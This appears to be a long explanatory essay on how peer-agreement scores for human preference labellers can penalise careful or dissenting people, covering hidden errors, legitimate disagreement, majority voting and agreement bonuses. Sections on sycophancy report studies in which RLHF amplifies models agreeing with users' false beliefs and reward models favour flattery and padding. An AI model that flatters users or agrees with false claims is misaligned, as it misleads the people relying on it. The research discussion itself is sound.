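When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, well below the 80% of typical labellers who choose the wrong answer on a hidden-error item in the example. Agreeing is also often right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A labeller who resisted flattery would therefore lose little on most items.

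She could lose more on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23 points. In Community Alignment, the majority slightly favoured her side on the same kind of claim. Her score would depend on who her peers were and how the employer had asked the question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer both as explanations for the difference between the datasets. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. The large gap among Chatbot Arena's users fits this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

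Even a weak preference for agreement matters, because training can amplify it. Shapira and colleagues derive a formula for how RLHF changes the mix of answers a model gives. In the simple case where all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, it becomes

share of agreeing answers after training = s × k^β / (s × k^β + 1 − s)

Here, s is the share of agreeing answers before training, k is the odds that labellers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards higher rewards.

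Suppose a user states a false belief, the untrained model agrees with it 30% of the time, and 11 of 20 labellers prefer the agreeing answer. Then k is 11/9, and with β at 5, the model agrees 54% of the time after training. If the employer removes three of the other nine labellers before training because they often disagree with the majority, k rises to 11/6 and the trained model agrees 90% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not study the removal of labellers, but their formula shows why removing a few dissenters can have a large effect.

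The formula also implies that training makes the model less sycophantic if most labellers prefer the correction. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they used 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and correction did on the rest. When the researchers repeatedly drew several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the first group of questions and fell on the second, as the theory predicts.

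### Long and polished answers

Many people suspect labellers of rewarding length, but the size of the effect varies widely. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of less than 2%. By contrast, in the multilingual project *PRIMEAPE* (2026), people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time.

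These figures don't prove a mistake, since a longer answer may contain more useful content. To separate style from content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more flattering, vaguer, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*). For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority choice.

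On average, people slightly disfavoured the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12), though they did like lists, while reward models favoured the exaggerated versions (+0.36). People chose the flattering version about half the time, compared with about 75% to 85% for the AI models used as judges. An employer who uses an AI model in place of human peers may therefore penalise a labeller for disliking padding or flattery when most people would have agreed with her.

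However, the conditions were unusually favourable, because each participant judged at most three pairs per study and, for most of the features, had to justify every choice in writing. Length, layout and content vary together in ordinary training data. In a sample of such data, when only one answer had a list, labellers chose that answer 65.5% of the time. They may have used lists as a shortcut, actually preferred them, or chosen those answers for their better content.

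Labellers who share a preference for good presentation aren't necessarily wrong either, since clear layout helps a reader. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated a human's and an AI's comments on a text about equally, sentence by sentence, but when asked for an overall preference, 43.9% chose the AI and 23.4% the human. The researchers attributed this preference to the AI's style and structure. Presentation becomes a problem for scoring when it decides a comparison that the content should have decided, because the labeller who reads the content then loses points.

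### Telling an insight from a slip

On routine items, it is reasonable to presume that the majority is right. In Paun and colleagues' tests, a simple majority vote recovered most of the known answers. Frequent disagreement is also not evidence of care. In *Bias in the Loop*, people with more negative attitudes to AI corrected its labels more often, but they also changed more correct labels.

In the worked example, the results depend heavily on the share of hidden-error items. For each labeller, the table gives the percentage of disagreements with the majority in which that labeller was right.

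| Hidden-error items | Paul right when he disagrees | Nora right when she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 27% |
| 5% | 10% | 49% |
| 20% | 33% | 82% |

If hidden errors are rare, even Nora's disagreements with the majority are mostly slips, and an employer who knows nothing else about an item should side with the majority. If 20% of items have hidden errors, siding with the majority means overruling her on 18 items where she was right to correct her on four.

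No good general estimate of this share exists. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary answers, where the crowd had found them in 4.3%, but their models date from 2023, and many errors don't affect which of two answers is better. In Jha's comparison, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the items compared. That is above the 6.7% at which Nora and Paul change places, although the disagreement doesn't show that the experts were right. The ranking reversal is therefore plausible in real projects, but nobody can assume it without checking.

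An expert could check this by reviewing a sample of each labeller's disagreements without knowing which answer the majority chose. If 20% of the items are hidden-error items, an expert who reviews 20 disagreements from each labeller should find Nora right in about 16 and Paul in about seven, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The expert should also review some items on which the labeller agreed with the majority, because Paul's disagreements don't include the mistakes he shares with the majority.

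The reviewer needs enough time as well as expertise. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way as labellers. The correct answers in their reading task came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. An employer can copy this by giving a sample of disputed items to new labellers and letting them take as much time as they want. If the new majority moves towards the answer that only Nora chose, the original majority probably shared an error.

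The pattern of a labeller's disagreements can show which items to check first. Careless mistakes should be scattered across all kinds of items. If most of her disagreements instead occur where the majority chose the longer or more confident answer, she may be finding errors that the others miss, or she may dislike that style. Someone has to read the answers to find out which.

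## When labellers disagree for good reasons

Nora disagreed with her peers because she found errors they had missed. Labellers can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake, because some requests have two sensible readings and people differ in taste, experience and values. Scoring by peer agreement lowers the minority's scores in both cases.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such disagreements in MultiPref and in the individual HelpSteer2 ratings. The HelpSteer2 ratings included items that NVIDIA had left out of its published data because labellers disagreed too much. They counted an item as split if labellers preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref items and 24% of HelpSteer2 items were split. Some labellers strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other on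 11% of all MultiPref items and 15% of all HelpSteer2 items.

### Why careful people choose differently

Zhang and colleagues listed ten causes after reading 100 split items from each dataset, and three of the researchers then tried the list on 50 more from each. The table shows the share of split items to which each main cause applied. The columns add up to more than 100% because an item could have several causes.

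| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. In one answer, the assistant introduced itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both answers are based on sensible readings of the request, and two labellers who read it differently would choose different answers. The developer can settle such cases with a policy, such as having the assistant ask what the user meant.

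Unclear instructions also lead labellers to disagree, although Zhang and colleagues do not list them as a cause. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A labeller could interpret those words according to company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why agreement is so often low. The employer is at fault in this case and can correct the problem by writing better instructions.

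Labellers' tastes differ even when they all understand the task. One AI model used 356 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another used 53. Zhang and colleagues found that people often disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

Other disagreements come from experience or values. A physicist and a newcomer may want different explanations of Schrödinger's cat. When a user asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one answer rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. A labeller's choice between them depends partly on which treatment of animals he considers acceptable, and clearer instructions would only tell him whose view to apply.

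Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labelling errors. Their evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they inferred the causes from the items. If one answer is long and the other short, the labellers may have disagreed about length, or one may have picked at random. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Some labellers would have changed their own answer if asked again. Still, their list of causes shows that many split items offer a careful person a good reason to choose either answer.

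### How a threshold removes a minority

Ten careful labellers compare the same 100 pairs of answers. Seven prefer brief answers and three prefer detailed ones. On 50 pairs, the only important difference is the amount of detail, so each labeller follows their own taste. On the other 50, taste makes no difference, and each labeller matches the consensus 90% of the time.

The consensus on the taste items is always the brief answer. Every labeller matches the consensus on 45 of the other 50 items. Members of the majority also match it on all 50 taste items and score 95%, while members of the minority match it on none of them and score 45%. If the employer drops everyone below 60%, all three labellers who prefer detail lose their work. Someone who flipped a coin on every item without reading it would score about 50%, more than these three careful labellers did.

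The dataset then appears to have improved. The figures below assume that labellers make mistakes independently of one another on items that don't depend on taste.

| | All ten labellers | The remaining seven |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement on taste items | 53% | 100% |
| Pairwise agreement on other items | 82% | 82% |
| Pairwise agreement overall | 68% | 91% |
| Kappa, positions shuffled | 0.35 | 0.82 |

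Ten people form 45 pairs. On a taste item, both people prefer brevity in 21 pairs and detail in three, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. After the removals, every remaining pair agrees. Kappa rises above the 0.8 that social scientists often ask for, although the remaining labellers make exactly as many slips as before.

The effect on training depends on how many people label each item. If all ten label every item and the employer keeps only the majority's choice, removing the three who prefer detailed answers changes nothing, because they were already outvoted. If three of the ten label each item, the majority favours the detailed answer on about 18% of taste items before the removals and on none afterwards. With one label per item, as in most of OpenAI's InstructGPT data, the share of labels favouring detail falls from 30% to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70/30 split implies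 a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the brief answer. When every label favours the brief answer, no finite gap fits the labels, so training keeps widening it.

The result also depends on the share of items where the choice is a matter of taste. If that share is t, a minority member scores 0.9 × (1 − t), which is below 60% when t is more than a third. Real tastes are less absolute than in the example. Someone who likes detail will sometimes find an answer too long, so real gaps would be smaller.

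An employer who looks beyond the overall scores can distinguish the three from people who click at random. They agree with one another on 91% of items and with members of the majority on 41%, whereas someone clicking at random agrees with everyone about half the time. A grid of agreement between each pair of labellers, which some labelling platforms provide, would show two groups. But this works only if labellers have labelled enough of the same items, which is rare in large projects.

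### Whose judgements a majority vote discards

The three people who liked detail could have come from any background, but if taste or values vary with background, the same groups may be outvoted repeatedly. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 paper by Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz as showing that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups and pass that bias on to models trained on the labels. This happens even if the employer keeps every labeller. Using a peer score based on the same votes to remove the people who are outvoted can make it worse.

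*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyses HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The labellers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set, 950 posts had split votes. On 405 of these (42.6%), all the labellers considered the post harmful but disagreed on whether it was hateful or only offensive. This is a moderate concentration, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third of the splits in each.

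HateXplain also includes the words each person highlighted as the reason for a label. Muhumuza and colleagues compared these words to test whether people had misread the posts. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had at least half of their highlighted words in common, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Their highlights overlapped about as much as those of pairs who agreed. This suggests that people who disagreed noticed the same content but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places, although even a careless labeller could highlight an obvious insult.

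Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three labels per post, they can't tell whether a dissenting labeller applied a different standard or made a mistake. HateXplain also has no information about the labellers' backgrounds, so the researchers can't tell which groups the majority outvoted. They cite a 2023 paper in which Fleisig and colleagues argue that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement attacks are a minority among the labellers.

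Chua and colleagues chose Malaysia because they expected its people to have several legitimate points of view. They ask, for instance, when the country became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Labellers who know the history equally well could prefer different answers.

In one experiment, 20 Malaysians of different ages and ethnic backgrounds judged AI answers to 107 prompts about local issues such as language, religion and work. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. On those prompts, a method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard another that most participants accepted.

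The 79% figure is less informative than it looks, because chance alone would produce a similar one. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. On the stricter test, which requires all three participants to accept more than one answer, 21.5% of prompts passed, against about 18% expected by chance. Chua and colleagues have better evidence in the participants' written reasons. On whether a private company should use Malay, for example, all three participants accepted a practical answer about business, and two of them also accepted one about language and national identity. The sample is also small. The researchers selected 44 people to cover different communities, and only 20 remained in the final analysis.

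Even so, the study identifies a problem with scoring people on forced choices. Participants accepted more than one answer in 70% of their judgements. If two people both find answers A and B acceptable but have to pick one, they may choose differently, and a peer score will count that as a full disagreement. Label Studio and similar programs can't distinguish this from a case where each person finds the other's choice unacceptable. Asking whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which is better, would separate the two cases.

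On some questions, recruiting different peers could turn a labeller's high score into a low one. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera (which includes Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment.

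### How many labellers each item needs

An employer who wants to see such differences needs to collect enough answers to the same item. If 70% of people would choose answer A and 30% would choose B, three labellers will all choose the same answer 37% of the time, and the item will look as though it has an obvious winner. Five labellers will be unanimous 17% of the time, and ten will be unanimous 3% of the time.

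In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how best to divide a fixed number of labels between more items and more labels per item, so that tests of AI models give repeatable results. They built a simulator based on five sets of labels about toxicity, safety, offensiveness and jobs. In each run, one simulated model answered as people do, and a second did the same with some noise added. The researchers then looked for the smallest total number of labels that would reliably show the first model to be better.

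The best division depended on the method used to score the models. One method checked whether a model's most common answer matched the most common human answer. The other compared the full spread of answers, so a 90/10 split counted as different from a 60/40 split.

| Dataset | Matching the majority: total labels | Labels per item | Matching the full spread: total labels | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
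| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five labellers per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. But when only the majority answer mattered, one or two labels per item were best in four of the five datasets, and the money was better spent on labelling more items.

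The largest numbers of labels per item wouldn't suit real projects either. With 1,000 labels and 120 per item, the test has only eight items, and in the last row of the table it has one. So few items can be enough in the simulator because it draws every item from the same distribution, but eight real prompts would cover very little of what users ask. The researchers say they couldn't afford to check their results by collecting new labels.

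The simulator also treated every label as independent, as if nobody had judged more than one item. In practice, a strict labeller is strict on every item, so his 20 labels carry less information than 20 labels from 20 people. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), resampled real labels while keeping track of who had given them. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments. Accounting for this raised the number of labels needed to compare models by majority answer from 500 to 2,500. For some measures based on the full spread, the number rose from 500 to 1,000.

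These studies are about testing models, not scoring labellers. An employer scoring labellers can use extra labels per item to find which items divide people, but still needs many answers from each labeller.

### Whose judgement the label is meant to record

Suppose the employer now knows that three careful labellers like detail. Whether their low scores are fair depends on why he asked for their labels. Coyne distinguishes three roles for labellers and divides one of them in two.

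A labeller can be an *extension* of the designers, who would label everything themselves if they had time. His job is then to choose what they would choose, and they can overrule his mistakes. He can instead supply *evidence*, either about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or about what people in a community think. Or he can have *authority* as a member of a representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect. The group's decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees with it, much as an elected assembly's decision would.

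| Role | Whom to hire | Does Coyne consider peer agreement a suitable check? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | People who judge as the designers do | Yes |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Yes |
| Evidence about people's preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | No |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | No |

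Agreement is a good sign only when labellers are all trying to meet the same standard, which can come from the facts or from what the designers want. If the labellers are supposed to reflect a divided population, they should disagree, and a score that penalises disagreement works against the employer's purpose in hiring them.

In the example of the ten labellers, the three are making mistakes if their job is to apply the designers' taste and the designers want brief answers. The fair response is to tell them what the designers want, since the instructions evidently didn't make that clear. If the labels are meant to show what users like, removing the three changes the estimate of people who want detail from 30% to zero, which is wrong. If the ten are there as representatives, removing the three excludes them for holding a minority view.

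Coyne's answer for the first two roles needs some qualification, because labellers who agree may all misunderstand what the designers want or, like Nora's peers, make the same factual error.

The case against peer comparison in the other two roles also has limits. Someone in a representative group who clicks at random doesn't represent anyone, and the employer still needs a way to find him. The employer could use items on which nearly everyone agrees, which are also the best items for detecting guessing. In the example, all ten careful labellers would score about 90% on them. But these items are hard to identify when each has only a few labels. If the employer discarded every disputed item, they would also miss someone like Nora, who does her best work on items where she is in the minority.

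Actual projects often mix the roles. Coyne counts OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example of extension because the researchers said they were aligning the model with their own preferences, and they screened labellers partly by how often the labellers agreed with them. He counts Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic as evidence because the crowdworkers decided what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Both projects had features that didn't fit the role he gave them. Anthropic, for example, discussed hard cases with its workers in an online chat, which may have made their judgements less independent.

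Coyne mainly recommends separating the questions and treating each according to its role. He would let designers set the tone of answers, ask knowledgeable people about factual accuracy, survey community standards on what is offensive, and seek representative input on whether an AI system should take a position on a controversial political question. A single overall choice between two answers combines all four. If the employer asked about accuracy separately and calculated a peer score from those answers alone, a labeller's taste for detail would no longer lower the score. This would require more questions per item, and developers would still have to decide how much each quality counts.

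### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Developers can also change how they use split votes. The simplest method is to train on vote shares, so that a seven-to-three vote for the brief answer becomes a target of 70% instead of a certain win. This keeps the minority's votes, but an ordinary reward model has trouble representing them because it gives each answer a single score. A gap of 0.85 between two scores, which corresponds to the 70% target, can mean either that 30% of people firmly prefer the other answer or that everyone finds the two answers close and chooses inconsistently.

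Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models score split items. They trained some models on majority choices and others on every individual label. With both kinds of model, the gap between the two responses' rewards was about as wide on split items as on items where people agreed. The researchers then tested whether a small gap predicts that labellers will be divided. Given one item with strongly divided labellers and one with agreement, random guessing picks the divided one 50% of the time. Models trained on MultiPref were right 46% of the time with majority choices and 44% with all labels, so keeping the individual labels didn't help by itself.

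Their alternative predicts a mean and a spread for each answer's reward. A difference of less than 0.5 between the rewards of A and B counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong one. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, about 2% of people strongly prefer A, almost nobody strongly prefers B, and the rest have a slight preference or none. If it is 2, the average is the same but people are more divided, with about 31% strongly preferring A and 16% strongly preferring B.

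On MultiPref, this model picked out the divided item 62% of the time and predicted people's choices as accurately as the ordinary model, at about 66%. Another version, which predicted the full distribution of ratings, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer could use such a model to set divisive items aside or give them less weight in labellers' scores, but at that level of accuracy, many of the items it flagged would not be divisive.

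Another method is to model each labeller separately. Muhumuza and colleagues compared three versions of a language model trained on HateXplain. One learned the majority label for each post and another learned the vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of 106 labellers and averaged those outputs to make a prediction.

| What the model learned | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong at the hateful/offensive boundary |
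|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Vote shares | 80% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Each labeller separately | 83% | 55% | 0.50 |

The researchers regard this as evidence that changing the training method can't repair the loss and that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by using a severity scale instead of separate categories. The accuracy figures are a poor basis for that conclusion. Accuracy requires one right answer per post, so a model that gave the minority's view would count as wrong however well it had learned that view. The fall in confidence is more relevant, because a model that is less confident on disputed posts can pass them to a person for review. Averaging the 106 outputs also brings back something close to a majority vote at the last step, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge.

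Modelling groups of labellers avoids automatically averaging their judgements. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer decides which people or groups should determine the result and in what proportions. A jury with the same makeup as the ten labellers would favour brevity by seven to three, while one with equal numbers from each side would be tied. For a comment attacking a particular minority, the developer could give members of that minority more seats. This requires information about labellers' backgrounds, which many datasets lack. It also requires recruiting people from the groups concerned, and Muhumuza and colleagues warn that reading abuse aimed at one's own community is harmful. They recommend voluntary participation, proper pay and mental-health support.

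### The developer still has to choose

A common reply to all these methods is that the finished system has to act, and can't send a user a 70/30 vote. Gordon and colleagues accept this. In a passage Coyne quotes, they write that no classifier can please every user, so "we have to make a choice". Chua and colleagues note that existing methods can model many preferences and still select one answer per prompt.

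Coyne argues that a company may decide matters of style itself because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. Deciding also keeps the company clearly responsible for the results, whereas if it defers to labellers, it can blame them for a bad outcome. On questions that affect the public and on which reasonable people disagree, he considers a representative body more legitimate than a few designers.

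When a request is ambiguous, an assistant doesn't always have to choose between the majority's answer and the minority's. It can ask what the user means or respond to several readings. Zhang and colleagues found that the tests developers use may discourage asking. An AI judge gave answers that covered several readings an average of 8.48 out of 10, and answers that asked for clarification 6.94. On the MultiPref items that divided people, an AI judge picked a winner 74% of the time, about as often as on items where people agreed. A developer who replaced human peers with such a judge would still be scoring labellers against one side of a genuine disagreement.

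A developer can choose one behaviour and still keep the labellers who preferred another. The developer in the example can choose brief answers and record that three labellers in ten wanted more detail, which would be useful if he later offered users a setting for length. He can also add the decision to the instructions and score labellers against it from then on. Scoring their earlier work against it would penalise them for not following a rule that didn't exist yet.

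## How labellers behave when agreement is rewarded

Some labellers may change their answers once they know which ones the employer rewards. Nora and the three labellers who liked detail gave their own opinions and scored badly for it. If their pay or next batch of work depends on matching other people, they have a reason to choose the answer they expect from others.

### What a bonus for matching pays for

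Suppose an employer pays a labeller ten cents whenever his answer matches that of another labeller picked at random. If he prefers answer B but thinks 60% of his peers will choose A, he expects to earn an average of six cents by answering A and four cents by answering B. His own opinion affects these amounts only by helping him predict what his peers will choose.

Sometimes a labeller's own preference is a strong enough clue to his peers' preferences that answering honestly earns him the higher expected reward. Suppose 80% of people prefer the longer answer on one kind of item, but only 30% do on a second kind, where the extra length is padding. A labeller with typical reactions finds that he prefers the shorter answer.

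| Share of items with padding | Chance of padding, given that he prefers the shorter answer | Peers he should expect to choose the longer answer | Answer that pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 41% | Shorter |
| 25% | 54% | 53% | Longer |

Suppose a labeller thinks the longer of two answers is padded. When padding is common, his reaction is good evidence that most peers will react the same way, so he can say what he thinks. When padding is rarer, his reaction makes him less sure that his peers will choose the longer answer, but he should still predict that they will. Honest answers are rewarded best only if holding an opinion makes that opinion the peer's most likely answer. This condition fails for anyone who has learned that his tastes are unusual.

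Dissent costs a labeller more when the bonus is for matching the majority of several peers than when it is for matching a single peer. If 60% of peers choose A, a majority of three chooses A 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73% of the time. With a ten-cent bonus, a labeller who prefers B and says so loses an average of two cents per item when the employer checks him against one peer, three cents with three peers, and almost five cents with nine.

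A dismissal threshold has a similar effect without any bonus. Nora scored 78%, just below a cut-off of 80%, although she found the error in 18 of the 20 hidden-error items. If she chose the well-written but wrong answer on those 18 items, her score would rise to 96%, but she would be right on 76 items instead of 94, no better than Paul. A labeller well above the cut-off can sometimes disagree without risking dismissal, so the pressure is greatest on people whose scores are already low.

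### What two labellers can safely agree on

Game theorists call a rule that rewards two people for giving similar responses "output agreement". Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, analysed such rules mathematically. Their main example is the ESP game, which collected labels for over a hundred million images. Two players see the same picture and score points when both type the same word, so a player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the other player may not know the species.

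Waggoner and Chen prove that a rule of this kind always has an equilibrium in which both people answer from common knowledge. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither person can improve on by changing alone. Common knowledge is what both people know, both know that the other knows, and so on. It may well include the fact that the picture shows a bird, but it does not include Nora's discovery that a statistic was invented.

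People who try to predict each other can also end up with something worse than common knowledge. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example with three possible situations. Their numbers also fit a labelling task in which Ines and Jon compare a polished answer with a plain one. Ines finds all the errors in the polished answer but can't tell whether Jon will notice them too.

| Share of items | Ines finds an error | Jon finds an error | Better answer |
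|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | No | Polished |
| 35% | Yes | No | Plain |
| 25% | Yes | Yes | Plain |

If both answer honestly, Ines is always right. Jon chooses the polished answer whenever he sees no error, so he is right, and agrees with Ines, on 65% of items.

Now the employer pays them for agreeing. When Ines finds an error, there is a 58% chance (35 out of 60) that Jon has missed it and will choose the polished answer. She does better by choosing it too, so she now does this on every item. If Jon works this out, he will also choose the polished answer on every item, even when he has seen the error. Their agreement then rises from 65% to 100%, but both are right on only 40% of items. On a quarter of the items, they both choose the polished answer despite knowing that the plain one is better.

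If Ines and Jon had answered from common knowledge, they would have chosen the plain answer every time and been right on 60% of items. Waggoner and Chen show that the loss can be far greater, with both people always giving an answer that is almost always wrong. The problem does not arise when people estimate an average and their pay falls with the square of the distance between their estimates, because their reasoning about each other then leads them to the common-knowledge estimate. This favours numerical ratings over forced choices, although the estimate still omits what only one person knows.

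These results assume that people care only about the payment, know how likely each situation is and can follow the other person's reasoning. A labeller who dislikes giving a false opinion would answer more honestly than Ines. But Ines needed only one easy step of reasoning, which was to consider what most people would like.

### Always picking the longer answer

Labellers can reach perfect agreement with much less thought if they all pick the longer answer. Kappa is then 1, and a Dawid-Skene model would rate them all as perfectly reliable. Shuffling the positions stops labellers from agreeing by always clicking on the left, because they see different answers there, but they can still all pick the longer answer.

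To see when this shortcut pays, suppose careful labellers agree with one another on 73% of items and choose the longer answer on 60%. With a ten-cent bonus for matching one random peer, the average bonus per item is as follows:

| Labeller | All peers read carefully | All peers pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 7.3 cents | 6 cents |
| Picks the longer answer | 6 cents | 10 cents |

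When their peers are careful, labellers who read both answers earn 1.3 cents more per item than those who only compare the answers' lengths. That is poor pay for several minutes of reading, so the shortcut is tempting even when nobody else uses it. Once about a quarter of the peers use it, the shortcut earns the higher bonus, even before counting the time it saves. If the employer also dismisses low scorers, it will start to lose careful readers, and the share of labellers who use the shortcut will rise further.

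Waggoner and Chen prove that when answers can't be checked against the truth, almost any payment rule has an equilibrium in which the answers carry no information. Designers who want to fix the incentive can hardly eliminate such an equilibrium, so they try to make honest work pay more than it does.

### What workers say about bans and rejected work

The best evidence on how labellers respond to pressure comes from studies of bans, unpaid work and rejected tasks, not of agreement scores. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied three labelling platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. Some of the workers' tasks closely resembled preference labelling, such as deciding which of two lists of search suggestions was better.

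One set of instructions told workers that the client valued their "individual opinion" and then warned that people who gave low-quality responses would lose their access and pay. Miceli and Posada found that "accurate" in such warnings meant whatever the client considered accurate. A worker called Gonzalo described a task on hateful posts in which the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful. He said a Latino would read it differently, but the client would mark that answer wrong.

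These workers had strong reasons to comply. The Venezuelan workers earned about 20 dollars a week on average. The platforms paid out only after a worker had earned between five and twelve dollars, so someone who lost access before then also lost what they had earned. One interviewee with diabetes relied on the work to pay for insulin.

Workers also helped one another give the expected answers. In online groups, they shared Spanish guides that translated the English instructions and explained how to avoid bans and keep accuracy scores high. At the Argentine company, teams met before a project to check, as a quality analyst put it, "that we all think in the same way". Much of this helps people understand the task. But when ten people follow the same guide, they agree partly because of the guide, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they reached the same judgement independently.

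Miceli and Posada recruited the Venezuelan workers through such groups and through other participants, so their sample may over-represent people who share advice. The threats documented in their study also concern the client's standard, not the majority's. Workers who try to guess what a client wants would plausibly try to guess their peers' answers if those answers decided their pay, but the interviews don't test this.

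For *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. They write that the threat of non-payment forces workers in the Global South to suppress their own cultural truths and guess "what the requester wants". They call this performative alignment.

Miceli and Posada's study is one of three sources that Munir and colleagues cite for the claim. The quoted phrase also appears in the study, in a note on how instruction documents prompt workers to think. The study supports the claim that clients demand compliance and that workers feel they have to give it, but it does not measure how many labels workers changed as a result. The review does not independently confirm the study's finding, because Posada co-wrote both.

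Munir and colleagues also argue that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers because they care about the subject and don't need to hurry. But they describe the more accurate people as having direct experience of the subject, so the difference may come from knowledge as much as from pay. They also go too far in saying that high agreement scores *require* an employer to eliminate dissenting people or labels, since clearer instructions can raise agreement too, and may have done so in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project.

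Workers on Mechanical Turk describe a similar concern with what employers measure. For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Huang, Fleisig and Klein surveyed American workers and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. When an employer set a minimum time for a task, 41.5% of workers said they did other things in the extra time. The researchers also quote a forum user who, after a warning against answering too fast, completed a survey, then made lunch and checked his messages before submitting it, so the employer recorded a longer time without getting the extra thought it wanted.

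These workers worry about rejected work because it lowers their approval rate, which many employers use to decide who may take a task. Some employers require 99%. A worker with 100 completed tasks falls below that after two rejections, so he can't often risk giving an unusual answer that he expects the employer to reject.

In Huang and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of workers said that a bonus increases their effort, though some added that this depends on trusting the employer to pay it. They were answering about bonuses in general. When the bonus is for agreement, a labeller can put the extra effort into predicting other people's choices instead of reading the answers, and that does not improve the data.

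### Testing an agreement bonus

None of this research compares labellers who receive an agreement bonus with labellers who don't, which would be the most direct test of the incentive. The test would need to use preference labelling, because people may care more or less about giving an unpopular opinion there than in a political survey.

A researcher could randomly assign labellers to two groups with the same instructions, items and average pay. One group would get a fixed amount per item, and the other would get part of its pay as a bonus for matching a peer. Some items would have a better answer that is known to be unpopular. In a separate session with no bonus, everyone would predict what most people would choose on similar items.

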